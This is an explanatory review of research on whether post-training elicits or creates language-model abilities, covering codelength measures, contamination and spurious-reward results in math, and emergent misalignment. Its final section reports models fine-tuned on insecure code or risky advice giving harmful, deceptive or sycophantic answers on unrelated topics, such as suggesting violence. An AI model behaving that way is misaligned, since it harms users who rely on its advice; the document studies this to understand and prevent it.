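Lack of room is an unlikely explanation for a limit of 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight. An adapter might be expected to run out of room at about the same number of bits per weight whether it is eliciting a skill or teaching one. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage directly and found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per weight. Adapters may store less, but the limit is far below that figure. Donoway and colleagues list the theoretical basis for these limits as an open question, so the limits are probably more useful for choosing an adapter's size than for diagnosing whether a skill was present.

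*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives simpler evidence by restricting how many weights can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Anything else the model needed to perform the task must already have been in the pretrained weights. On some tasks, though, much of the gain from training up to 100 weights might come from learning the answer format.

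### The training method changes the number of bits

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. Suppose the quick run had used a learning rate so low that the model barely changed during the first epoch, and the loss was 2.0 bits on each of the five labels. If later epochs lowered the test loss to the same 0.2 bits, EDL would be 5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 9.0 bits instead of 2.5. The quick run would then have a higher EDL than the slow run, even though its starting model, examples and final test loss were unchanged.

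Donoway and colleagues see this dependence as a feature, since some methods extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same method for every comparison and reporting how much EDL varies between datasets or between random orders of the same examples. Using the same method may not be enough if a learning rate suits one target better than another, so here too the targets should rank in the same order at several learning rates.

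EDL is also only an estimate of the number of bits that training wrote into the weights. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) discuss a common estimate that subtracts the final model's loss on the training data from the online codelength. They call it non-rigorous because it does not come with a way to reconstruct the model from that many bits. EDL has the same limitation, since it differs only in using test loss.

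*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) has its own method, which does allow reconstruction. A student model generates possible training samples, a teacher model chooses among them, and the code records only the choices. A choice takes few bits when student and teacher already agree, so the code does not have to record unpredictable details of the original data. The paper reports that the estimate by subtraction is typically several times larger than the length of this code. If it were too large by the same factor for every target, the order of the targets would not change, but the factor may differ between targets.

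David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measure bits after training, so their calculation doesn't use the losses during training. They compress a trained adapter as far as possible while keeping at least 90 percent of its improvement in held-out loss. They report the result in bits per adapter weight, and it still depends on the compression method. With the amount of computation fixed, datasets with more distinct content needed more bits. The size of the improvement did not determine the number of bits.

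They also measured the same three datasets on seven pretrained models, and the order of the datasets changed from model to model. This is direct evidence that the information a target requires depends on the model, as naturalness does by definition.

Some of the bits in an adapter can even be harmful. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions paired with correct final answers but with worked solutions taken from other questions. Its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 77.6 to 23.7 percent. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9 percent, higher than before this training. Much of the recovery came from making the update smaller, but the adapter had evidently also learned something useful from the bad data, which remained after heavy compression. A large adapter, or a large number of bits, is therefore not in itself evidence that the model had to learn a lot.

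### Elicitation as a change in probabilities

EDL applies only to supervised training, in which each example comes with a label to encode. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers an account that also covers reinforcement learning. It distinguishes post-training that makes a model more likely to do things it could already do (elicitation) from post-training that expands what it can do (creation).

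Their account borrows the idea of *free energy* from physics. Let p₀ be the pretrained model's probabilities for the possible answers to a prompt, and q the probabilities after training. Each answer y has an energy E(y), which is low if the training favors that answer. Training then looks for the q that minimizes

F(q) = (average energy under q) + β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets how strongly the training penalizes such movement. The solution is

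q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(−E(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In reinforcement learning, an answer's energy is its reward with the sign reversed. In supervised fine-tuning, one can choose energies that make q match the demonstrations. Either way, the formula multiplies probabilities that the pretrained model already assigned, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

The multiplication can produce sudden improvements. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1 time in 1,000 and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With β at 0.2, the formula raises the right answer's probability to 13 percent. With β at 0.1, it rises to 96 percent. A benchmark would show a large improvement, although the model could already produce the answer.

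A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so Li and Liu do not count everything with a nonzero probability as within its reach. They define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviors it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They then distinguish four cases:

| Case | The behavior before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
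| Covered by demonstrations | The model produces it regularly | Make it more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | It appears only among many samples | Make it common |
| Barrier crossing | It requires a chain of unlikely steps | Add search, feedback on steps, or tools |
| Unsupported | It is out of reach | Add new information or a different learning process |

Elicitation can draw out behaviors that the pretrained model produces rarely as well as those it produces reliably. To find out whether a gain came from making a rare behavior common, Li and Liu recommend giving the pretrained model more attempts and checking whether it produces the behavior. A model that succeeds 1 time in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Encoding the first demonstration of that successful answer takes about 10 bits, so the skill would probably count as one the model already had under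 both the sampling test and the codelength measure.

The sampling test and EDL can disagree about long chains of steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The whole solution then has a probability of about one in a million, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Yet a demonstration takes only 20 bits to encode, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed. If a few demonstrations were enough for the model to get every step right, EDL would be low and suggest elicitation, whereas the sampling test would suggest that training had created a new ability. Both results would be informative, because the skill would be easy to reach with demonstrations but hard to reach by only sampling answers and checking them.

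One objection to the account is that reinforcement learning discovers strategies that no one demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can help create abilities, but they attribute this to the search, tools or outside feedback that let the model reach new answers. They also reject the view that supervised fine-tuning is weaker because it only imitates. Demonstrations can come from a search procedure or a stronger model, and can contain solutions the trained model would never have found. In their view, the name of the training method does not determine whether a skill is new.

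They report no experiments and offer no standard way to measure accessible support. If the pretrained model had enough attempts, almost any behavior would count as accessible, so the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the number of attempts allowed. A claim that training created a skill is therefore incomplete without that number.

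## Mathematics: learned reasoning, memorized answers and leaked test questions

The lowest counts come from mathematics, where researchers have reported large improvements after training a model on a single problem. Memorization can make such a count misleading. A model can memorize the training solutions during fine-tuning, and it may already have memorized the test questions if its pretraining data included them, a problem known as *contamination*.

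### Fitting labels that mean nothing

A low training loss shows very little about a target, because a large network can fit almost any labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in standard training sets random labels. Ordinary image networks still fitted these labels almost perfectly, although they did no better than chance on new images. Counting gradient steps until the training loss is near zero will therefore give a number even for random labels, and the count for a real target will include an unknown amount of memorization.

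Scores based on examples the model has not yet trained on avoid this problem, which is why shuffled labels brought excess description length close to zero. These scores help less with targets like the medical identifiers, which a model can only memorize.

Another remedy is a control target, such as the random word tags in Voita and Titov's experiment. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the idea for probes in 2019 as *control tasks*. Each word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can do well on new sentences, but only by memorizing each word's tag.

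Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a small probe scores 97 percent on real tags and 70 percent on random ones, while a large probe scores 97 and 93. The large probe's 97 percent is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe can memorize random tags nearly as well as it can predict parts of speech.

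Subtracting accuracies does not always work. On ELMo's lowest layer, the difference in accuracy, called selectivity, was negative, although the codelength was clearly shorter for the real tags. Subtracting codelengths is better for comparing learning speeds.

### Right answers before copied ones

In mathematics, researchers can look for memorization without a control target, because a problem has one right answer but many ways to reach it. A model that repeats the training solution may only have memorized it, but one that finds a different solution has presumably learned something about solving such problems. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, based a measure on this difference. They had noticed that copies of a model fine-tuned at different learning rates could all be nearly perfect on the training problems but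 differ greatly on new ones.

After each epoch m, they record two things about every training problem. Accₘ is the share of the model's sampled answers that end in the right result. Perpₘ is the perplexity of the training solution, which is low when the model finds its exact wording easy to predict. Once the perplexity is no higher than a threshold p, they treat the solution as memorized and stop giving credit for right answers:

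MaskedAccₘ = Accₘ if Perpₘ > p, otherwise 0

*Pre-memorization accuracy* is then

PreMemAccₘ = min { highest MaskedAcc in epochs 1 to m, Accₘ }

This is the best accuracy the model has reached on the problem before memorizing the solution. The minimum matters only if accuracy later falls below that level, which is uncommon.

Here is a constructed example. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? The training solution is "6 × 8 = 48 rolls. 48 − 30 = 18 rolls." After two epochs, a model might write that 30 rolls are three full trays and 6 rolls from a fourth, which leaves 2 rolls and two full trays, or 18. By the fourth epoch it writes out the training solution word for word. The table compares this problem with a harder one, using a threshold of 1.5:

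| Epoch | Rolls: accuracy | Rolls: perplexity | Rolls: pre-memorization accuracy | Harder problem: accuracy | Harder problem: perplexity | Harder problem: pre-memorization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.4 | 30% | 0% | 2.6 | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 1.8 | 70% | 10% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 1.3 | 70% | 85% | 1.3 | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.05 | 70% | 100% | 1.05 | 10% |

The model ends up with perfect accuracy on both problems, but on the harder one it goes almost directly from wrong answers to the memorized solution. Its accuracy before memorization averages 40 percent across the two problems. If the whole training set were like them, Kang and colleagues would predict about 40 percent accuracy on new problems.

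They tested such predictions on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using the word problems in GSM8K and the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. Across runs, they varied the learning rate by a factor of a thousand, along with the number of epochs and the size of the training set. Pre-memorization accuracy explained 94 percent of the variation in test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K and 95 percent on MATH. For Gemma, the figures were 97 and 88 percent.

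These figures are slightly inflated, because Kang and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and dataset by trying many values and keeping the best predictor of test accuracy. However, a threshold chosen from one to three runs also worked well for other runs, and one chosen on half of the test problems worked on the other half. Using the same threshold for every problem is crude, because if there is only one natural way to write a solution, a model may predict it well without having memorized it, and would then get no credit for solving the problem.

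Pre-memorization accuracy is also informative about single problems. Kang and colleagues made fine-tuned models start their answers with "First" or "We know that", which the training solutions did not. Accuracy fell much further on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy, as one would expect if the models could only recite those solutions. Adding reworded versions of these problems to the training set also let Llama reach the same accuracy on GSM8K with half as much data as adding reworded versions of random problems.

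Pre-memorization accuracy cannot detect contamination, though. If the training and test problems were both in the pretraining data, a model may remember the answers to both and explain them in its own words. Its pre-memorization and test accuracy would then both be high and still match.

### One training problem

The smallest numbers of training problems come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which doesn't show the model any solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards those with a correct final result, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from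 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

Most of the problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems that the model hardly ever answered correctly, so it received almost no rewards for them. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

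One of the successful problems is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The model could usually do every step except the last, finding the cube root of 2,048. In 128 attempts before training, it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, 57.8 percent of the time. The rewarded answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, and the model gave it 6.3 percent of the time. It is hard to see what this problem could have taught the model about the geometry and number theory in MATH-500.

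The model also trained heavily on its one example, making 1,024 attempts at the problem in each step. It was solving the problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising for over a thousand more steps, by which time it had made more than a million attempts. In the terms used earlier, this was a great deal of adjustment based on almost no evidence.

### Rewards for wrong answers, or for nothing

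Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the correct answers as well. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
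| A wrong answer that the model commonly gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50 percent chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards act as a control target because they contain no information about mathematics. Correct rewards gained only 7.7 points more than random rewards. *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) argues that this difference is a biased estimate of what correct rewards contribute, because part of it comes from making the model give its own most common answer more often. The table is consistent with that argument, since rewarding the most common answer produced all but 2 points of the gain from correct rewards.

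The same rewards mostly failed on other models. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models often got worse with random or wrong ones. Shao and colleagues found that training on one problem also often failed to help models outside the Qwen family, although Wang and colleagues had reported gains for a small Llama model.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to a habit the Qwen model already had. It wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers and predicted the output, since it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9 percent of those answers and 28.0 percent of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

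Prompting alone could produce part of the same gain. When Shao and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 36.2 to 60.4 percent, nearly two-thirds of the gain that Wang and colleagues got by training that model on one problem.

It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, stops pushing up a token's probability within an update once it has grown by 20 percent of its starting value. A token that starts at 50 percent reaches this limit at 60 percent, but one that starts at 90 percent can never reach it, because its limit would be 108 percent. Shao and colleagues think the limit therefore favors whatever the model already tends to do, and they found that the coding habit did not grow reliably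 without it. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the limit affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens when they trained the same model, and that scores often rose without the limit.

The starting scores are another reason for caution. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few solved examples. The count of one may therefore largely reflect how badly the researchers' prompts suited the model before training.

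### Finishing the test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the beginning of each test question. One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

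The table shows how often two models completed questions exactly when they saw the first 60 percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Solving a problem with part of it missing requires guessing the missing part, so this is strong evidence that many of the questions were in Qwen's pretraining data. The completion rate fell to zero on the two tests that came out after the model.

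This also casts some doubt on Ye and colleagues' result, in which a larger Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1 percent on AIME 2024 after training on 817 examples. The smaller Qwen model could complete 6 of the 30 AIME questions from memory. If the larger model remembered the same six and no others, memory would account for at most 20 of its 57 percentage points, and the remaining 37 or more would still be impressive for so few training examples.

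Training data can be contaminated even if the model hasn't memorized the test answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave correct answers when they changed the numbers in familiar test questions. Nathan Lambert, one of their co-authors, suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the model had trained on near-copies of the questions with different numbers. Such a model would have learned a method for each type of question, but its test score could still be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar problems.

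### Which rewards helped on clean questions

To eliminate contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones. Exact answers were too rare to provide a useful signal, so the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the right one.

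Only this reward produced steady improvement. The trained model eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the five-step gains to the model learning the answer format. When the reward was highest for the worst answers, performance collapsed.

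Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. But their new problems are not only unseen but also of a different kind. They are long calculations with decimals, which require little except accurate arithmetic, so a habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for them. The two AIME tests are a closer comparison because they come from the same competition. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, every reward other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. These figures are noisy because each test has only 30 questions, but they also suggest that much of the benefit of uninformative rewards depended on familiar questions.

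In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of memorization inside the models. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, it got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers (their perplexity fell) but worse at predicting the questions and answers as a whole (the perplexity of the full text rose). In LLaMA and OLMo, both perplexities rose. Neither of those models could complete test questions that had been cut short from memory, but the newer Qwen3-8B could.

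Scores on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench also rose slightly after training with random or wrong rewards. Correct, wrong and random rewards all improved results on the same questions, so Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting and to skills the model already had.

Their evidence that memorization caused the larger gains on MATH-500 is less conclusive. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but the model could also have improved by formatting its answers properly or using Python more often. They also count MinervaMath among the contaminated tests, although Qwen could complete only 0.4 percent of its questions.

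One experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much memory contributed. They located a group of neurons that seemed to trigger remembered answers, and weakened them whenever a detector flagged a question as probably leaked. The model then again failed 19 (15 percent) of the 128 MATH-500 questions it had started to get right. The detector flagged no questions on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. The intervention was deliberately mild and covered a single layer, so memory may account for well over 15 percent of the gain, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for most of it.

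### Random rewards without leaked questions

Other results suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also helped a Llama model that had been trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. In one run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. They take this as evidence against the contamination explanation, but they write that both the original Llama and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens the argument. More useful evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was probably contaminated too but gained much less, so contamination does not guarantee a large gain.

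*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence because it tested saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in training on newly generated word problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5 percent of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards by 4.3. The developers then continued training on a smaller, more selective mixture of data. Shortly after this second stage began, the model solved 13.5 percent, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

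The model could not have remembered the answers to these problems, though the new mixture may have made it familiar with problems of this kind. The effect was also inconsistent. Four of the eight runs with random rewards reached 59.0 percent or more and accounted for most of the average gain. Of the 12 copies from the later stage, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8 points.

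In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a math problem but replaced the problem with random tokens. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23 percent. The best run was selected by test score, so 68.5 percent is not typical, but it shows that a model can improve greatly without seeing any training problems.

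### What the single example showed

The success of training on one problem showed that Qwen2.5-Math was already close to a high score on MATH-500. It did not show that the model learned to reason from that problem, since random rewards gave most of the same gain. It also did not show why the model was so close. Answer format, the habit of writing code and memory of the questions probably all contributed, but nobody has measured their shares precisely. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still describes the explanation of the random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

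Learning speed can still be informative when the test questions are new to the model. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5 percent of the generated problems. After the same training with correct rewards, one copy reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

The researchers who made the original claims accept part of this criticism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the answer format may account for most of the gain from some training problems, and that it accounts for a large part of the gain from the full training set. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They still attribute the gains to GRPO's limit and the coding habit, and they do not mention contamination in the abstract. A summary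 published with *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing training methods on several model families and using random or wrong rewards as a control.

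## Misaligned behavior learned and unlearned: how data and training settings change the count

Random rewards may have raised math scores partly by strengthening habits that the models already had. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers can also strengthen misaligned behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines this *emergent misalignment* as a rise in misaligned behavior outside the subject of the training data, caused by fine-tuning but not by a loss of ability.

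Training examples of risky financial advice fit at least two targets, giving bad advice about money and being harmful in general. The examples are all about money, so a model that starts to misbehave on other subjects must have got most of the general disposition from earlier training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model reached the general solution more easily than the narrow one. In that sense, general harmfulness may be a more natural target for these models than harmfulness on a single subject.

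If so, a few examples should be enough to bring out a broad disposition or restore a good one. One study found that 40 good examples reversed emergent misalignment, but its researchers then noticed that the good answers were long.

### Forty examples of good advice

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned the same model. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer that GPT-4o wrote. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either on risky, then safe, then risky answers, or on safe, then risky, then safe ones. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter, and others used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change a weight matrix.

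During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment rose sharply when the model was trained on risky answers. It then fell within 40 safe examples, or five gradient steps, and another full phase of risky answers did not bring it back. The results were similar for both kinds of adapter. Taken at face value, they suggest that good behavior was so natural for this model that less than 1 percent of the safe data restored it, and that thousands of risky examples could no longer undo it.

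However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, they could misalign the realigned model again. They report in their abstract that the effect mostly disappeared, and they conclude that length largely explained the rapid realignment.

The evidence that misalignment returns is stronger than the evidence that realignment is slower. Rao and colleagues describe the model as going through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, but they show the equal-length runs in a single plot and state no rates, so it is unclear how many examples realignment takes when the lengths match. They also used one model and mainly one dataset, though they mention similar trends with medical advice.

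They did not test why length matters. One possibility is that 40 long answers contain much more text than 40 short ones, so a count of examples understates the amount of training. Another is that the 40 examples taught the model a simple rule, to write long answers, and its behavior improved because its long answers resembled the careful ones from its original post-training. Training on long risky answers and short safe ones would help distinguish these explanations.

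A second sign of easy realignment was that gradients were smaller during the safe phase, which Rao and colleagues interpret as the model needing weaker updates. But longer answers could also explain this, because averaging the loss over more tokens tends to make gradients smaller.

A control for length is easy to build. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. When they trained with adapters, having the model also write a one-sentence reason after each label raised accuracy by 4.0 points. An irrelevant sentence of the same length did not help, so the extra text alone cannot explain the improvement.

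### What a model knew before it was misaligned

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, asked where misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers for each of the 12 pairings of a subject (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any pairing then brought misalignment close to zero. This supports the idea that realignment is easy, although the result is about how far realignment goes, not how few examples it needs.

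They also built an artificial version in which they controlled everything the model learned, by training GPT-2 small from random weights on sequences of symbols. Each task had two possible answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first. They labeled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither was harmful. They first trained the model to give the aligned answer in every domain, then trained it to give the misaligned answer in one domain, which stood in for a subject like medicine.

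The better the model had learned a task, the more the misaligned answer spread to other domains. One explanation is that well-learned tasks were also easier to misalign in the training domain. When Askin and colleagues adjusted for this, the relationship was weaker but still present, though it rests on only six tasks.

The pretraining data also mattered, but only for hard tasks. When the misaligned answer's share of that data increased from 32.5 to 100 percent, its spread on the hardest task roughly doubled, from about 7 to 15 percent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

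In these results, the switch from one answer to the other spread across domains even though the answers had nothing to do with harm. Broad misalignment therefore does not prove that a model has a unified concept of being harmful. Misalignment could spread simply because the model performs a task the same way in every domain, so that a change made in one domain affects the others.

### Training loss, schedules and predictions

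Zhang and colleagues found that, for most of their models and datasets, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. A dataset that seems to misalign a model quickly may therefore just be one that the model fits quickly.

They also looked for a way to make a model learn the narrow data without the broad effect. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five *learning-rate schedules*, which set how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest such gap in alignment shrank as they sampled more test answers, which suggests that these gaps were mostly noise. At least for this dataset, the schedule made little difference to alignment at a given training loss.

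Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before fine-tuning. A linear model using these activations predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. We can use this to identify which questions are likely to get bad answers, but not how many fine-tuning examples it takes to produce them.

One of their datasets shows why such experiments need a control. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. An experimenter who had used only the downvoted answers would have attributed all of the misalignment to their poor quality.

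Domingues and colleagues included controls of this kind for 12 of their 13 datasets. Each control paired the same prompts with good answers and used the same training settings and random seed. Misalignment in the controls was close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning does not always cause it.

They also found that misalignment is several targets rather than one. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed. Two models could therefore reach a threshold such as "20 percent of answers misaligned" in different ways, one by becoming deceptive and the other by becoming abusive. The rate also depends on the test questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, so the number of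 examples needed to reach a threshold depends on them too.

### When tuning the learning rate changes the winner

Researchers comparing training methods have found that settings matter a lot, and the same applies to comparing targets. Alderete and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, on labeling prompts. They first used conventional learning rates, with 15 seeds for each method, and full fine-tuning scored 84.6 percent while LoRA scored 82.6 percent.

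They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and chose the best rates on separate validation data. With the new rates and 15 fresh runs of each method, LoRA scored 84.4 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1. Both original rates had been four times too high, but full fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the difference.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found the same problem across a whole field. Of 64 papers proposing or testing improvements to LoRA, 46 had used a single fixed learning rate. Lee and colleagues compared standard LoRA with nine variants. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods came within 0.84 percentage points of each other at their best rates. The table shows how the choice of rate affected two of the methods, standard LoRA and a variant called PiSSA, when they trained Gemma-3-1B on math with a batch size of 64:

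| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA seems clearly better at the two lower rates, and LoRA at the two higher ones, but their best scores are almost the same.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Where the loss bends sharply, a large step overshoots the lowest point, so the best learning rate is roughly proportional to one over the curvature. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's starting point had about ten times the curvature of standard LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

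Two targets can differ in the same way, because changing the training labels changes the shape of the loss. In the simplest case, the loss is a bowl with curvature c, and a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − ηc

Here is the number of steps that two constructed targets need to reduce that distance to a tenth or less:

| Learning rate | Target A, curvature 1 | Target B, curvature 10 |
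|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 9 | Never |
| Best rate for each target | 1 | 1 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, B looks about ten times as natural as A. At 0.25, each step takes B farther from the bottom, so it looks unlearnable. The difference disappears when the rate is tuned separately for each target. Real models have many curvatures and no rate lets them learn in one step, but a single fixed rate can favor one target for the same reason.

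### Batch size, rank, epochs, seeds and order

Other settings interact with the learning rate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-3-1B, LoRA's best learning rate rose from 0.0002 with batches of 16 to 0.0011 with batches of 128. A researcher who changes only the batch size therefore also changes how far the learning rate is from its best value. Adapter rank had a smaller effect. On math, the LoRA variant PiSSA was up to 1.7 points behind standard LoRA at ranks of 32 or less and 0.3 points ahead at rank 256, even with tuned learning rates.

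Whether a method appears to prevent misalignment can depend on the number of training epochs. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by restricting changes to certain internal features. It worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned in longer runs. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 0.0000375, while the one-epoch runs used a rate that fell steadily from 0.000075 to zero. The average rate over the first epoch was the same, so the longer runs did not begin with much stronger training.

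With the conventional learning rate, Alderete and colleagues' LoRA scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds, about as large as the gap between the two methods. Tuning reduced the standard deviation to 0.65. They cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so small differences in results between datasets could be due to chance.

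The order of training phases can matter too. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the misalignment rate fluctuated more when the model had trained on safe answers before the risky ones. The number of bad examples needed to misalign a model may therefore depend on what it trained on just before.

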